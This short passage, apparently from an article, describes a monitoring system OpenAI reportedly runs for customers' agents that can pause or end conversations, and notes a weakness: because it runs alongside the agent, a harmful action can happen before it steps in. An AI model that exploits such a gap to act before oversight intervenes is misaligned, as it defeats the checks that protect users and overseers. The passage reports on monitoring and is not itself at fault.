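OpenAI uses a similar system for customers' agents, where the system can automatically pause or end a conversation. It runs alongside the agent, so a harmful action can still happen before it intervenes.
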